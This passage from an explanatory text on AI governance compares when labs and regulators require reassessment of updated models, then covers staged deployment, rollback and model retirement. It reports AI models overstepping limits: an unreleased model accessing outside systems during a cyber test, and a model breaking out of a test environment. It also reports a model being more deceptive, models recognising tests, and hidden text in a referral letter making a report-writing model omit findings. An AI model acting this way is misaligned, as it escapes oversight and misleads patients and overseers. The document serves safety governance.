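| Measured capability | The new version solves many more hacking tests | Abilities the tests don't cover |
| New tools or access | The model can now run commands on other computers | Changes inside the model |
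| Incidents | The model has broken out of a test environment | Harm that hasn't happened yet |

Compute and time are easy to check, even for an outsider with access to the records, but they are only loosely related to danger. Measured capability is more closely related, but the developer has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. Developers usually deal with this by running quick, automated tests on each version and using the results to decide whether to do a full assessment.

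### How Anthropic replaced its numbers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, had two numerical triggers. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had one, which meant either of two things:

- Its effective compute had risen at least fourfold, as measured by automated tests in risky subjects.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

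Effective compute measures an improvement in performance by the amount of extra training compute that would have produced it. If a new version performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute, its effective compute has risen fourfold, even if the improvement came from better methods and used no extra compute. Anthropic couldn't measure improvements made after the main training this way, so it counted months instead. The official responsible for the policy could also order an assessment at any time.

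Small gains added up under this rule because Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed. Three updates that each multiplied effective compute by 1.7 would together have multiplied it by 4.9, so the third would have triggered an assessment.

The time limit was originally three months. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, and then extended the limit to six months. Anthropic (2026) says the delay produced better tests and that the longer interval would prevent rushed ones. That is plausible, although Anthropic itself decided to extend the deadline it had missed.

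Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and contains neither of the old triggers. Instead, Anthropic promises:

- a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it offers to the public and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports
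- a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed
- a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed

Anthropic (2026) gives general reasons for the rewrite but doesn't explain why it dropped these two numbers. Its main technical reason is that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a danger threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the results no longer show that the risk is low, but they don't show that it is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. This probably made the old triggers less useful, since a rule for choosing which models to examine closely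 matters less once nearly all of them need close examination.

Under the new schedule, a Risk Report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months after publication. A model released the day after the coverage date might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months, unless Anthropic judges it significantly more capable. Until then, customers would usually have only its system card, the document that developers publish with a new model.

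Each new model can also become the baseline for the next, because a system card that analyses a model's risks counts as a public analysis. Three modest improvements in a row might then never count as "significantly more capable", although the regular Risk Reports would eventually cover them.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing report on safeguards doesn't address. It has two main levels. At High, a model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, such as by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. At Critical, it could create a new kind of threat. Examples of what the framework covers include:

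- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- AI agents that substantially advance what such systems can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use them
- significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if these make the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable
- small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable

An internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. It also recommends what to do about each model, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations.

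OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties. The earlier document concerns harms such as thousands of deaths, but this one also covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI will update its report on a model if its reasons for accepting the model's risks have been "materially undermined". OpenAI also records conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold.

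Recording those conditions produces reassessment triggers that fit the model. Suppose a developer accepts a model's hacking risk because the model solves fewer than 20% of a set of hacking tests and has no internet access. If the score reaches 20%, or someone connects the model to the internet, the reason for accepting the risk no longer holds and a new assessment is due.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a further risk assessment when a later version of a released model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The original 2024 version set a goal of testing models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's first draft framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every twofold increase. The three companies chose multiples of two, four and six, which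 suggests that nobody had strong evidence for any of them. All three later replaced their numbers with judgments.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is in this category. Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

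The Code's safety and security chapter sets two levels of review. Throughout a model's life, the developer runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points it chooses. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, the compute used to produce answers, stage of development, who has access, or the tools the model can use. If the results are worrying, the developer must look more closely.

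The full process has four steps: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce any that aren't. A developer must complete it before first placing a model on the market, and again under Measure 7.6 if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The Code's examples of such grounds include further training, new tools, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents involving it or a similar model. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the process before releasing the changed model. It may reuse any earlier work that still applies.

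Measure 7.6 also requires an updated report on a developer's most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI lists three exceptions: the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, a more capable model is due in less than a month, or the model is "similarly safe or safer". The Code's version of the first exception is narrower because it also requires the model's tendencies, tools and access to be unchanged. A model that has become more deceptive without becoming more capable would meet OpenAI's version but not the Code's.

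To count as similarly safe, a model must pass a comparison with a reference model, separately for each kind of risk:

1. The reference model's risks are acceptable, typically because it has been through the full process, and the developer knows enough about it to compare the two.
2. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
3. The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
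4. The developer knows of no difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk.

A model that qualifies still needs an assessment before release, but it doesn't need the six-monthly update or the outside testing that the Code otherwise calls for.

The third condition depends heavily on what counts as negligible. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an equally capable old one on ten benchmarks whose random errors are independent. With no margin, the new model would pass only if it scored no higher than the old one on any benchmark, which would happen in about 1 in 1,000 comparisons. If the developer ignored differences of up to two standard errors, the new model would pass about 79% of the time. A wide margin would also let through models that are more capable, so the developer should set the margin before seeing the scores, as the hospital did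 with its non-inferiority margin. Low scores are also weaker evidence of low capability if the model recognises the tests.

### When another company modifies the model

Many companies fine-tune a model that someone else built. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, such a company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk.

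Suppose the original model took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train. A company modifying it would become a provider if the modification took about a third of that, or 1.7 × 10²⁶ calculations, which few companies could afford. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use a third of the 10²⁵ threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is 50 times lower, so a customer could become a provider because its supplier kept the original figure secret.

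The test is easy to apply, but compute is a poor measure of how far a model's behaviour has changed. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuning that made GPT-4o misaligned used far less than a third of the compute used to train the model. The vendor of the hospital's report-writing software could do similar damage while staying well below the limit, although it might still have duties under the rules for medical devices or high-risk systems.

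California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets no such number for modifications. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough.

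OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to decide when a changed model needs re-review. The framework describes when OpenAI runs lighter tests and when it updates its EU reports, but it doesn't define a substantial modification for California. OpenAI may apply similar reasoning there, but readers can't check whether it has followed its own rule.

### Three updates to compare

Suppose a developer fully assessed its main model in January and plans three separate updates in March:

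- **A compressed version.** It costs a tenth as much to run and is slightly less capable.
- **A new tool.** The model itself is unchanged, but it can now run commands on other computers. It solves 45% of a set of hacking tests, up from 10%.
- **Heavy further training.** The developer adds 40% to the original training compute, and the model solves 60% of the tests without the new tool.

The policies would probably treat them as follows:

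| | Compressed version | New tool | Heavy further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | No full assessment | Full assessment if the tests show a fourfold gain or the responsible official orders one | Full assessment if effective compute has risen fourfold |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Next Risk Report | Next Risk Report, or sooner if Anthropic counts this as a more capable model | Separate analysis at release |
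| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Usually no extra safeguards | Review if the earlier reports no longer apply | Review |
| EU Code of Practice | Lighter tests, possibly "similarly safe" | Full process before release | Full process before release |
| SB 53 | Probably no new report | Unclear | New report |

The compressed version's low price may make it more useful to attackers, even though it looks the safest. Suppose the original model succeeds at a difficult attack in 2% of attempts, at $10 each, and the compressed one in 1%, at $1 each. An attacker with $1,000 can expect 2 successes with the original and 10 with the compressed version. A test that compares success per attempt would still show the compressed version as safer. Compression can also weaken a model's refusals, so a developer should test those before calling the new version similarly safe.

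OpenAI says that compressed or fine-tuned versions of a model below its High threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe they have become significantly more capable. This exemption doesn't cover versions of a model that reaches the threshold. OpenAI treated two cheaper models in the GPT-5.6 family as High for both cyber and biological risks, like the flagship, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

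The new tool is the hardest case for triggers based on training, because adding it involves no training. Anthropic's old policy partly allowed for this by requiring full assessments to consider what attackers could achieve with extra software around the model. If the January assessment had already tested a similar tool, the March change might add little risk. The Code addresses the problem most directly by naming access to additional tools as a possible reason to repeat the full process. Under SB 53, the answer depends on whether an unchanged model with a new tool counts as a "modified version" of that model.

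Further training triggers a review under almost every policy. But the developer has used only 1.4 times the original compute, so a rule based on raw compute wouldn't require a review even if its threshold were only double the original. A rule based on effective compute might. If another company had done this training, it would count as a provider under the Commission's guidelines because it used 40% of the original compute. At 30% it wouldn't, even if the resulting model solved just as many hacking tests.

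### Two reviews of OpenAI's Astra models

In August 2026, a capability trigger and an incident led OpenAI to change its plans. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that tests and expert assessments could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that incident, an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

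OpenAI tightened its test environments and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimates that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with suitable tools, the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

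After internal safety tests, OpenAI shelved the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

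This shows that a developer's own review can stop a finished model shortly before release, at a real commercial cost, but not how many unsuitable models pass such reviews, because outsiders rarely learn about those. The reported fault was in the model's behaviour, whereas most of the triggers above concern capabilities. Two versions can be equally good at hacking while one deceives its users more often. A policy of reviewing only "significantly more capable" models could have missed GPT-6.1's problem, so developers should test the behaviour of every version they release.

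Developers may also need to test a model earlier, because an unreleased model can do harm inside the company, as the August incident showed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. By November, OpenAI was describing separate controls for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

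### Should developers judge their own changes?

In nearly all these policies, the developer decides whether a change is significant, and deciding that it is means more work and perhaps a delay. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, and so will be "grading its own homework". Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research, or if the trust that helps oversee Anthropic requests the review.

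The blogger thezvi adds in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A company that can rewrite its triggers can do so just as a model approaches them. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice and its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons once.

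Those revisions also support the case for flexibility. Anthropic says the threshold for automated research, meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement, has been hard to define in measurable terms. A fixed threshold would have preserved any mistakes in the first version. Williams and Freund point out that strict rules also give a developer a reason not to admit it has crossed a threshold, when crossing it leads to costly safeguards or a pause. They were initially rather negative about Anthropic's new policy, but came to think that honesty about its limits was better than promises Anthropic wouldn't keep.

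Fixed thresholds can stay useful for years. OpenAI included its Critical cyber threshold in its first draft framework in December 2023, and the threshold still served to identify Astra as a special case more than two and a half years later. The 2025 framework was less complete on what to do once a model reached the threshold. It required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold, but it was still rewriting the framework after Astra had come close.

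Developers could therefore keep fixed triggers for starting a review while changing the tests as methods improve. A trigger such as a fourfold rise in effective compute prevents a company from postponing a review indefinitely, even though the threshold may be arbitrary. Time limits have to match the pace of releases. A six-month limit that started when OpenAI classified Astra on 1 September would not have expired until March 2027, after the company had shelved GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2.

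Triggers can also back each other up, as the hospital's two models do under the "any one" rule. But a judgment of capability and a list of risky tools are likely to fail together if the same team applies both to the same test results. A scheduled review date doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, so it is a crude but useful backup.

Outsiders could check the decisions not to review. Anthropic already commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its judgments were right. Suppose a developer releases 50 updates in a year, fully reviews 5, and records a reason for skipping each of the other 45. If 9 of the skipped updates should have had a review, an auditor who examines 10 of the 45 at random has about a 92% chance of finding at least one of them.

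## Putting the changed model into service and rechecking the backup

Once a new version has passed its tests and reviews, somebody still has to exchange it for the old one while patients keep arriving. Engineers usually do this in stages, so that a fault the tests missed affects few people before someone notices it. For an update to model A of the X-ray alarm, the steps might be:

1. Run the new version unseen beside the old one, on real images.
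2. Compare the two versions' decisions, both alone and combined with model B.
3. Write down which results would stop the release.
4. Let the new version decide for a small share of patients.
5. Widen the release in stages if the results stay within the limits.
6. Keep the old version ready to take over again.

### Running the new version unseen

The new version reads every image and the system records its answers, but the ward still receives only the old version's decisions. Software engineers call this shadow deployment, and medical researchers call it a silent trial.

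*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes Google's mammography AI running this way at 12 NHS screening sites in London. The team had set the AI's threshold using data from 2016. On new patients in 2023, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks, the team made the threshold stricter, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. In live use, the original threshold would have sent a large number of cases to arbitration, but here it didn't affect anyone's care.

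The same trial could provide little evidence about missed cancers, because screening found only 73 cancers among 9,266 cases. If the AI had missed 7 of them, the 95% interval for its miss rate would have run from about 4% to 19%.

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested staged upgrades on a simulated robot arm. Running new versions in the background revealed 40% of upgrade faults invisible to tests in an isolated environment. When the researchers installed each new version immediately, 60% of activations were unsafe by the sixth round of upgrades. The staged process had no unsafe activations, though the robot completed slightly fewer tasks (67.4% compared with 72.9%).

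Unseen running also measures delays and shows whether the new version can read the hospital's files. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that unseen running can't establish whether a tool reduces staff workload, because staff never see the output. The method works badly for a system whose actions affect its later inputs. If an unseen driving program signals the car to brake, the car carries on, and every later camera image shows the results of the old program's driving.

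Reviewers can start with the images on which the two versions disagree, since the others would lead to the same decision. They should also combine the new version's answers with model B's under the voting rule. If the new version, whose answers the ward doesn't see, finds a collapsed lung that both current models missed, the patient needs help at once, so a radiologist outside the ward should check every disagreement as it occurs. Hospitals have little official guidance on such questions. A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found huge variations in how silent trials are run and measured.

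### How long each stage must run

A single hospital with 10,000 images a year would need 18 months to collect the 15,000 that the 3/n rule requires for a 1-in-5,000 fault, while 100 such hospitals together would need less than a week. If the alarm's maker can coordinate all 100, a release might look like this:

| Stage | Images | Patients with a collapsed lung | Rarest fault with a 95% chance of appearing |
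|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen at all 100 hospitals, two weeks | 38,000 | 380 | 1 in 13,000 images |
| Live at 5 hospitals, one month | 4,200 | 42 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Live at 25 hospitals, one month | 21,000 | 210 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Live everywhere, first month | 83,000 | 830 | 1 in 28,000 |

The unseen stage covers far more images than the first live stage without putting patients at risk, although it roughly doubles the computing for model A. The live stages are still needed to show how staff respond to the new version. Radiologists might, for example, trust it too much.

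A fault can also go unnoticed at first. A crash is obvious within minutes, but staff may not discover a missed collapse until a radiologist reads the image or the patient gets worse. The maker should wait for the radiologists' readings and patient outcomes before widening the release.

### The first live stage and its stopping conditions

Engineers call a small live release a canary. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of those requests, so 1% of all requests fail. An overall error rate of 1% can look like ordinary noise, so the monitoring software has to report each version's errors separately.

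Google also warns against comparing the weeks before a release with the weeks after it, because many other things change over time. Comparing both versions over the same period is safer. Even then, the inputs may be shifting, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds that the same shift may have corrupted the new version. For instance, if a faulty X-ray machine prompted the retraining, the new model may have learned from that machine's bad images.

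The two groups can also affect each other. Suppose all the hospitals share a team of remote radiologists, and the new version sends them twice as many images. The queue then grows for everyone, so the five hospitals with the new version look no worse than the rest. The maker therefore needs fixed limits, such as a maximum waiting time, as well as comparisons between the groups.

Everyone involved should agree on the stopping conditions before the first live image, when nobody yet has a result to defend. Two conditions for the five hospitals might be:

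| Stop if there are | Expected from a sound version | Chance of stopping a sound version | Chance of stopping one with twice the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more false alarms in a week | 19 | about 1% | over 90% |
| 5 or more missed collapses in a month | 2 | about 6% | about 41% |

The first condition works well. The second would, more often than not, let a version that missed twice as many patients continue, because five hospitals see only about 42 collapsed lungs a month. The main evidence on misses still has to come from old images of known cases, and the small release mainly limits the damage if that evidence was wrong. A doubled miss rate would mean about 2 extra missed patients a month at five hospitals, compared with about 42 across all 100.

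Some events, such as an image that crashes both models, should stop the release without any statistical analysis. The doctor on duty should be able to switch back to the previous model without waiting for a meeting.

Staged release catches only some problems. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimated that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

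### How a better model can weaken the pair

Suppose two X-ray models each miss 5% of collapsed lungs and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. By the formula for joint failures, both miss the same patient in 1.2% of cases. Model A's developer then releases an upgrade that misses only 3%, but its errors have a correlation of 0.6 with model B's. The joint failure rate is now:

β = 0.03 × 0.05 + 0.6 × √(0.03 × 0.97 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.024

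For every 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, the numbers are:

| | Before the upgrade | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Model A misses | 50 | 30 |
| Model B misses | 50 | 50 |
| Both miss | 12 | 24 |
| Model B catches, of model A's misses | 38 | 6 |

The developer can truthfully report 40% fewer misses, while a hospital that uses both models will miss twice as many patients. The upgrade would have helped the pair only if the correlation had stayed below about 0.28.

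The correlation can rise even if the developers share no data. An upgrade may mostly fix errors on easier cases, which model B already caught, and leave the hard cases that both models miss. More accurate language models tend to share more errors, which fits this explanation.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, provide real figures for a pair made up of software and people. They ran two versions of Transpara, the software used in the Swedish MASAI trial, on 117,709 old Norwegian screening examinations, each of which two radiologists had read. If any score below the maximum of 10 counts as a miss, the software missed:

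| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Of 737 cancers that the radiologists found | 95 | 48 |
| Of 200 cancers diagnosed after screening had missed them | 110 | 111 |
| Of all 937 | 205 | 159 |

The new version missed 22% fewer cancers, but nearly all the gain was in cancers the radiologists had found without it. The number that both missed didn't fall, and the error correlation implied by these counts rose from about 0.42 to 0.53. Some of the 200 later cancers were probably invisible at screening, so no upgrade could have found them all. The new version also shared more of the radiologists' false alarms, giving the top score to 963 of the 3,071 women they had recalled unnecessarily, up from 774.

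Three rules follow for anyone who runs such a pair:

- **Measure the joint failure rate again whenever any member changes.** If model B is unchanged, its saved answers on the test images are enough, so only the new version has to run.
- **Don't upgrade every member at once.** If both models change on the same day, no tested version remains to catch a new fault, and staff can't easily tell which change caused it.
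- **Record what the members share.** The list should include each one's supplier, base model, training data and hosting company. Two products with different names may be fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and an update to that model would change both.

### Why going back can fail

The last step assumes that the old version will work when the hospital needs it again. The quickest way to switch back is to keep both versions running and redirect the images from one to the other, which Google calls blue/green deployment. This takes about twice the computing power. Without a similar arrangement, rollback can be slow. For example, OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o.

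According to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the most common obstacle to rolling back is a change in how programs store or exchange data. Suppose the new version of model A gives scores from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, and engineers raise the alarm threshold from 0.5 to 50 to match. If staff then restore only the old model, a score of 0.9 will fall below the new threshold and no alarm will sound.

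AWS avoids this by splitting such a change in two. Engineers first update every program to read both formats while the old one stays in use. They usually wait a few days before writing in the new format. After that, they can safely undo the second change but not both, because the original software can't read the new records.

Other systems may also have been adapted to the new version. In the earlier example of a recalibrated risk score, the vendors of the anaesthetic and ward-monitoring systems would have adjusted their products to the new scores, and restoring the old scores would disrupt those products again. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore recommends rolling back the whole recorded configuration, including the data processing the model depends on.

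The old version may also have a security flaw that the new one fixes. Suppose hidden text in a referral letter could make the old report-writing model leave out a finding. Once the supplier has announced the fix, attackers know what to try, and a rollback exposes the hospital to the attack again. The hospital needs a repaired copy of the old version, or a fallback that doesn't use it, such as having a radiologist write the reports.

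Only a rehearsal shows whether all this works. Willison (2022) quotes a description of Amazon's DynamoDB database, whose engineers learned that a rollback may not return a system to its original state. Before each release, they now install the new software, deliberately roll it back and test the result. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases where a new version's behaviour drifted after activation.

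### The A320 rollback of November 2025

Aviation provides a large, well-documented example of a rollback, although the software was a conventional program, not a learned model. A JetBlue Airbus A320 briefly pitched down without a command from the pilots. According to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, an analysis of the incident showed that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The suspected source of the problem was version L104 of the elevator aileron computer, part of the flight-control system.

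On 28 November 2025 the European regulator ordered airlines to put the earlier version, L103+, back into the affected aircraft before their next flight. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which later replaced that order, explains that an aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where technicians could do the work. Each aircraft has two of these computers, and a second copy of L104 would have had the same weakness as the first. In its *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), Airbus told airlines to change both.

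On most newer aircraft, the repair essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of 2,007 aircraft might need the change, at three hours of work each.

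This was possible because the old version was still available and approved, technicians could identify the version in each computer, and an aircraft is safe on the ground. The regulators also acted before anyone had proved the cause, when Airbus had identified the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor. A stopping condition that required proof would have left the aircraft flying with L104.

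In July 2026 EASA clarified that airlines could install either the old version of the computer or a later one that Airbus had approved. It also reminded them that two earlier directives restrict which units they may fit, so they couldn't choose just any older version.

### When the supplier withdraws the old version

Airlines could reinstall L103+ because it still existed. A hospital that uses a language model on a supplier's servers loses this option when the supplier shuts the model down. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, after which requests to the model fail. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. It may act faster for safety or legal reasons. Recent examples on the two companies' own platforms include:

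| Model | Notice | Shutdown | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |

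The staged release described above takes about 75 days to make the new version live everywhere, longer than Anthropic's minimum notice. A customer with a similar schedule has to start testing a replacement before the notice arrives. Anthropic helps by listing the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, such as 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5.

A forced change can also destroy a pair's diversity. Suppose a hospital uses GPT-5 to write a report and o3 to check it. OpenAI shuts down both models on the same day and suggests the same replacement for both. If the hospital follows this advice, the same model will write and check the report. At least one replacement should come from elsewhere, and the hospital has to measure the new pair's joint failure rate before the shutdown date.

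OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with the models they are based on, and from 6 January 2027 its self-service customers can't start new fine-tuning. A vendor that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write short findings would have to get the same behaviour another way, so the change is much larger than one would expect from a new version number.

The tests used to compare model versions may also stop working. Anthropic has removed the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, from the latest version of its programming interface. A hospital that ran its tests at the least random setting will have to repeat each question more times instead.

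OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model available after its shutdown date. A hospital can also choose a model with downloadable weights as one of the pair and keep its own copy. That model may be less capable than the newest hosted ones, but the hospital decides when it changes.
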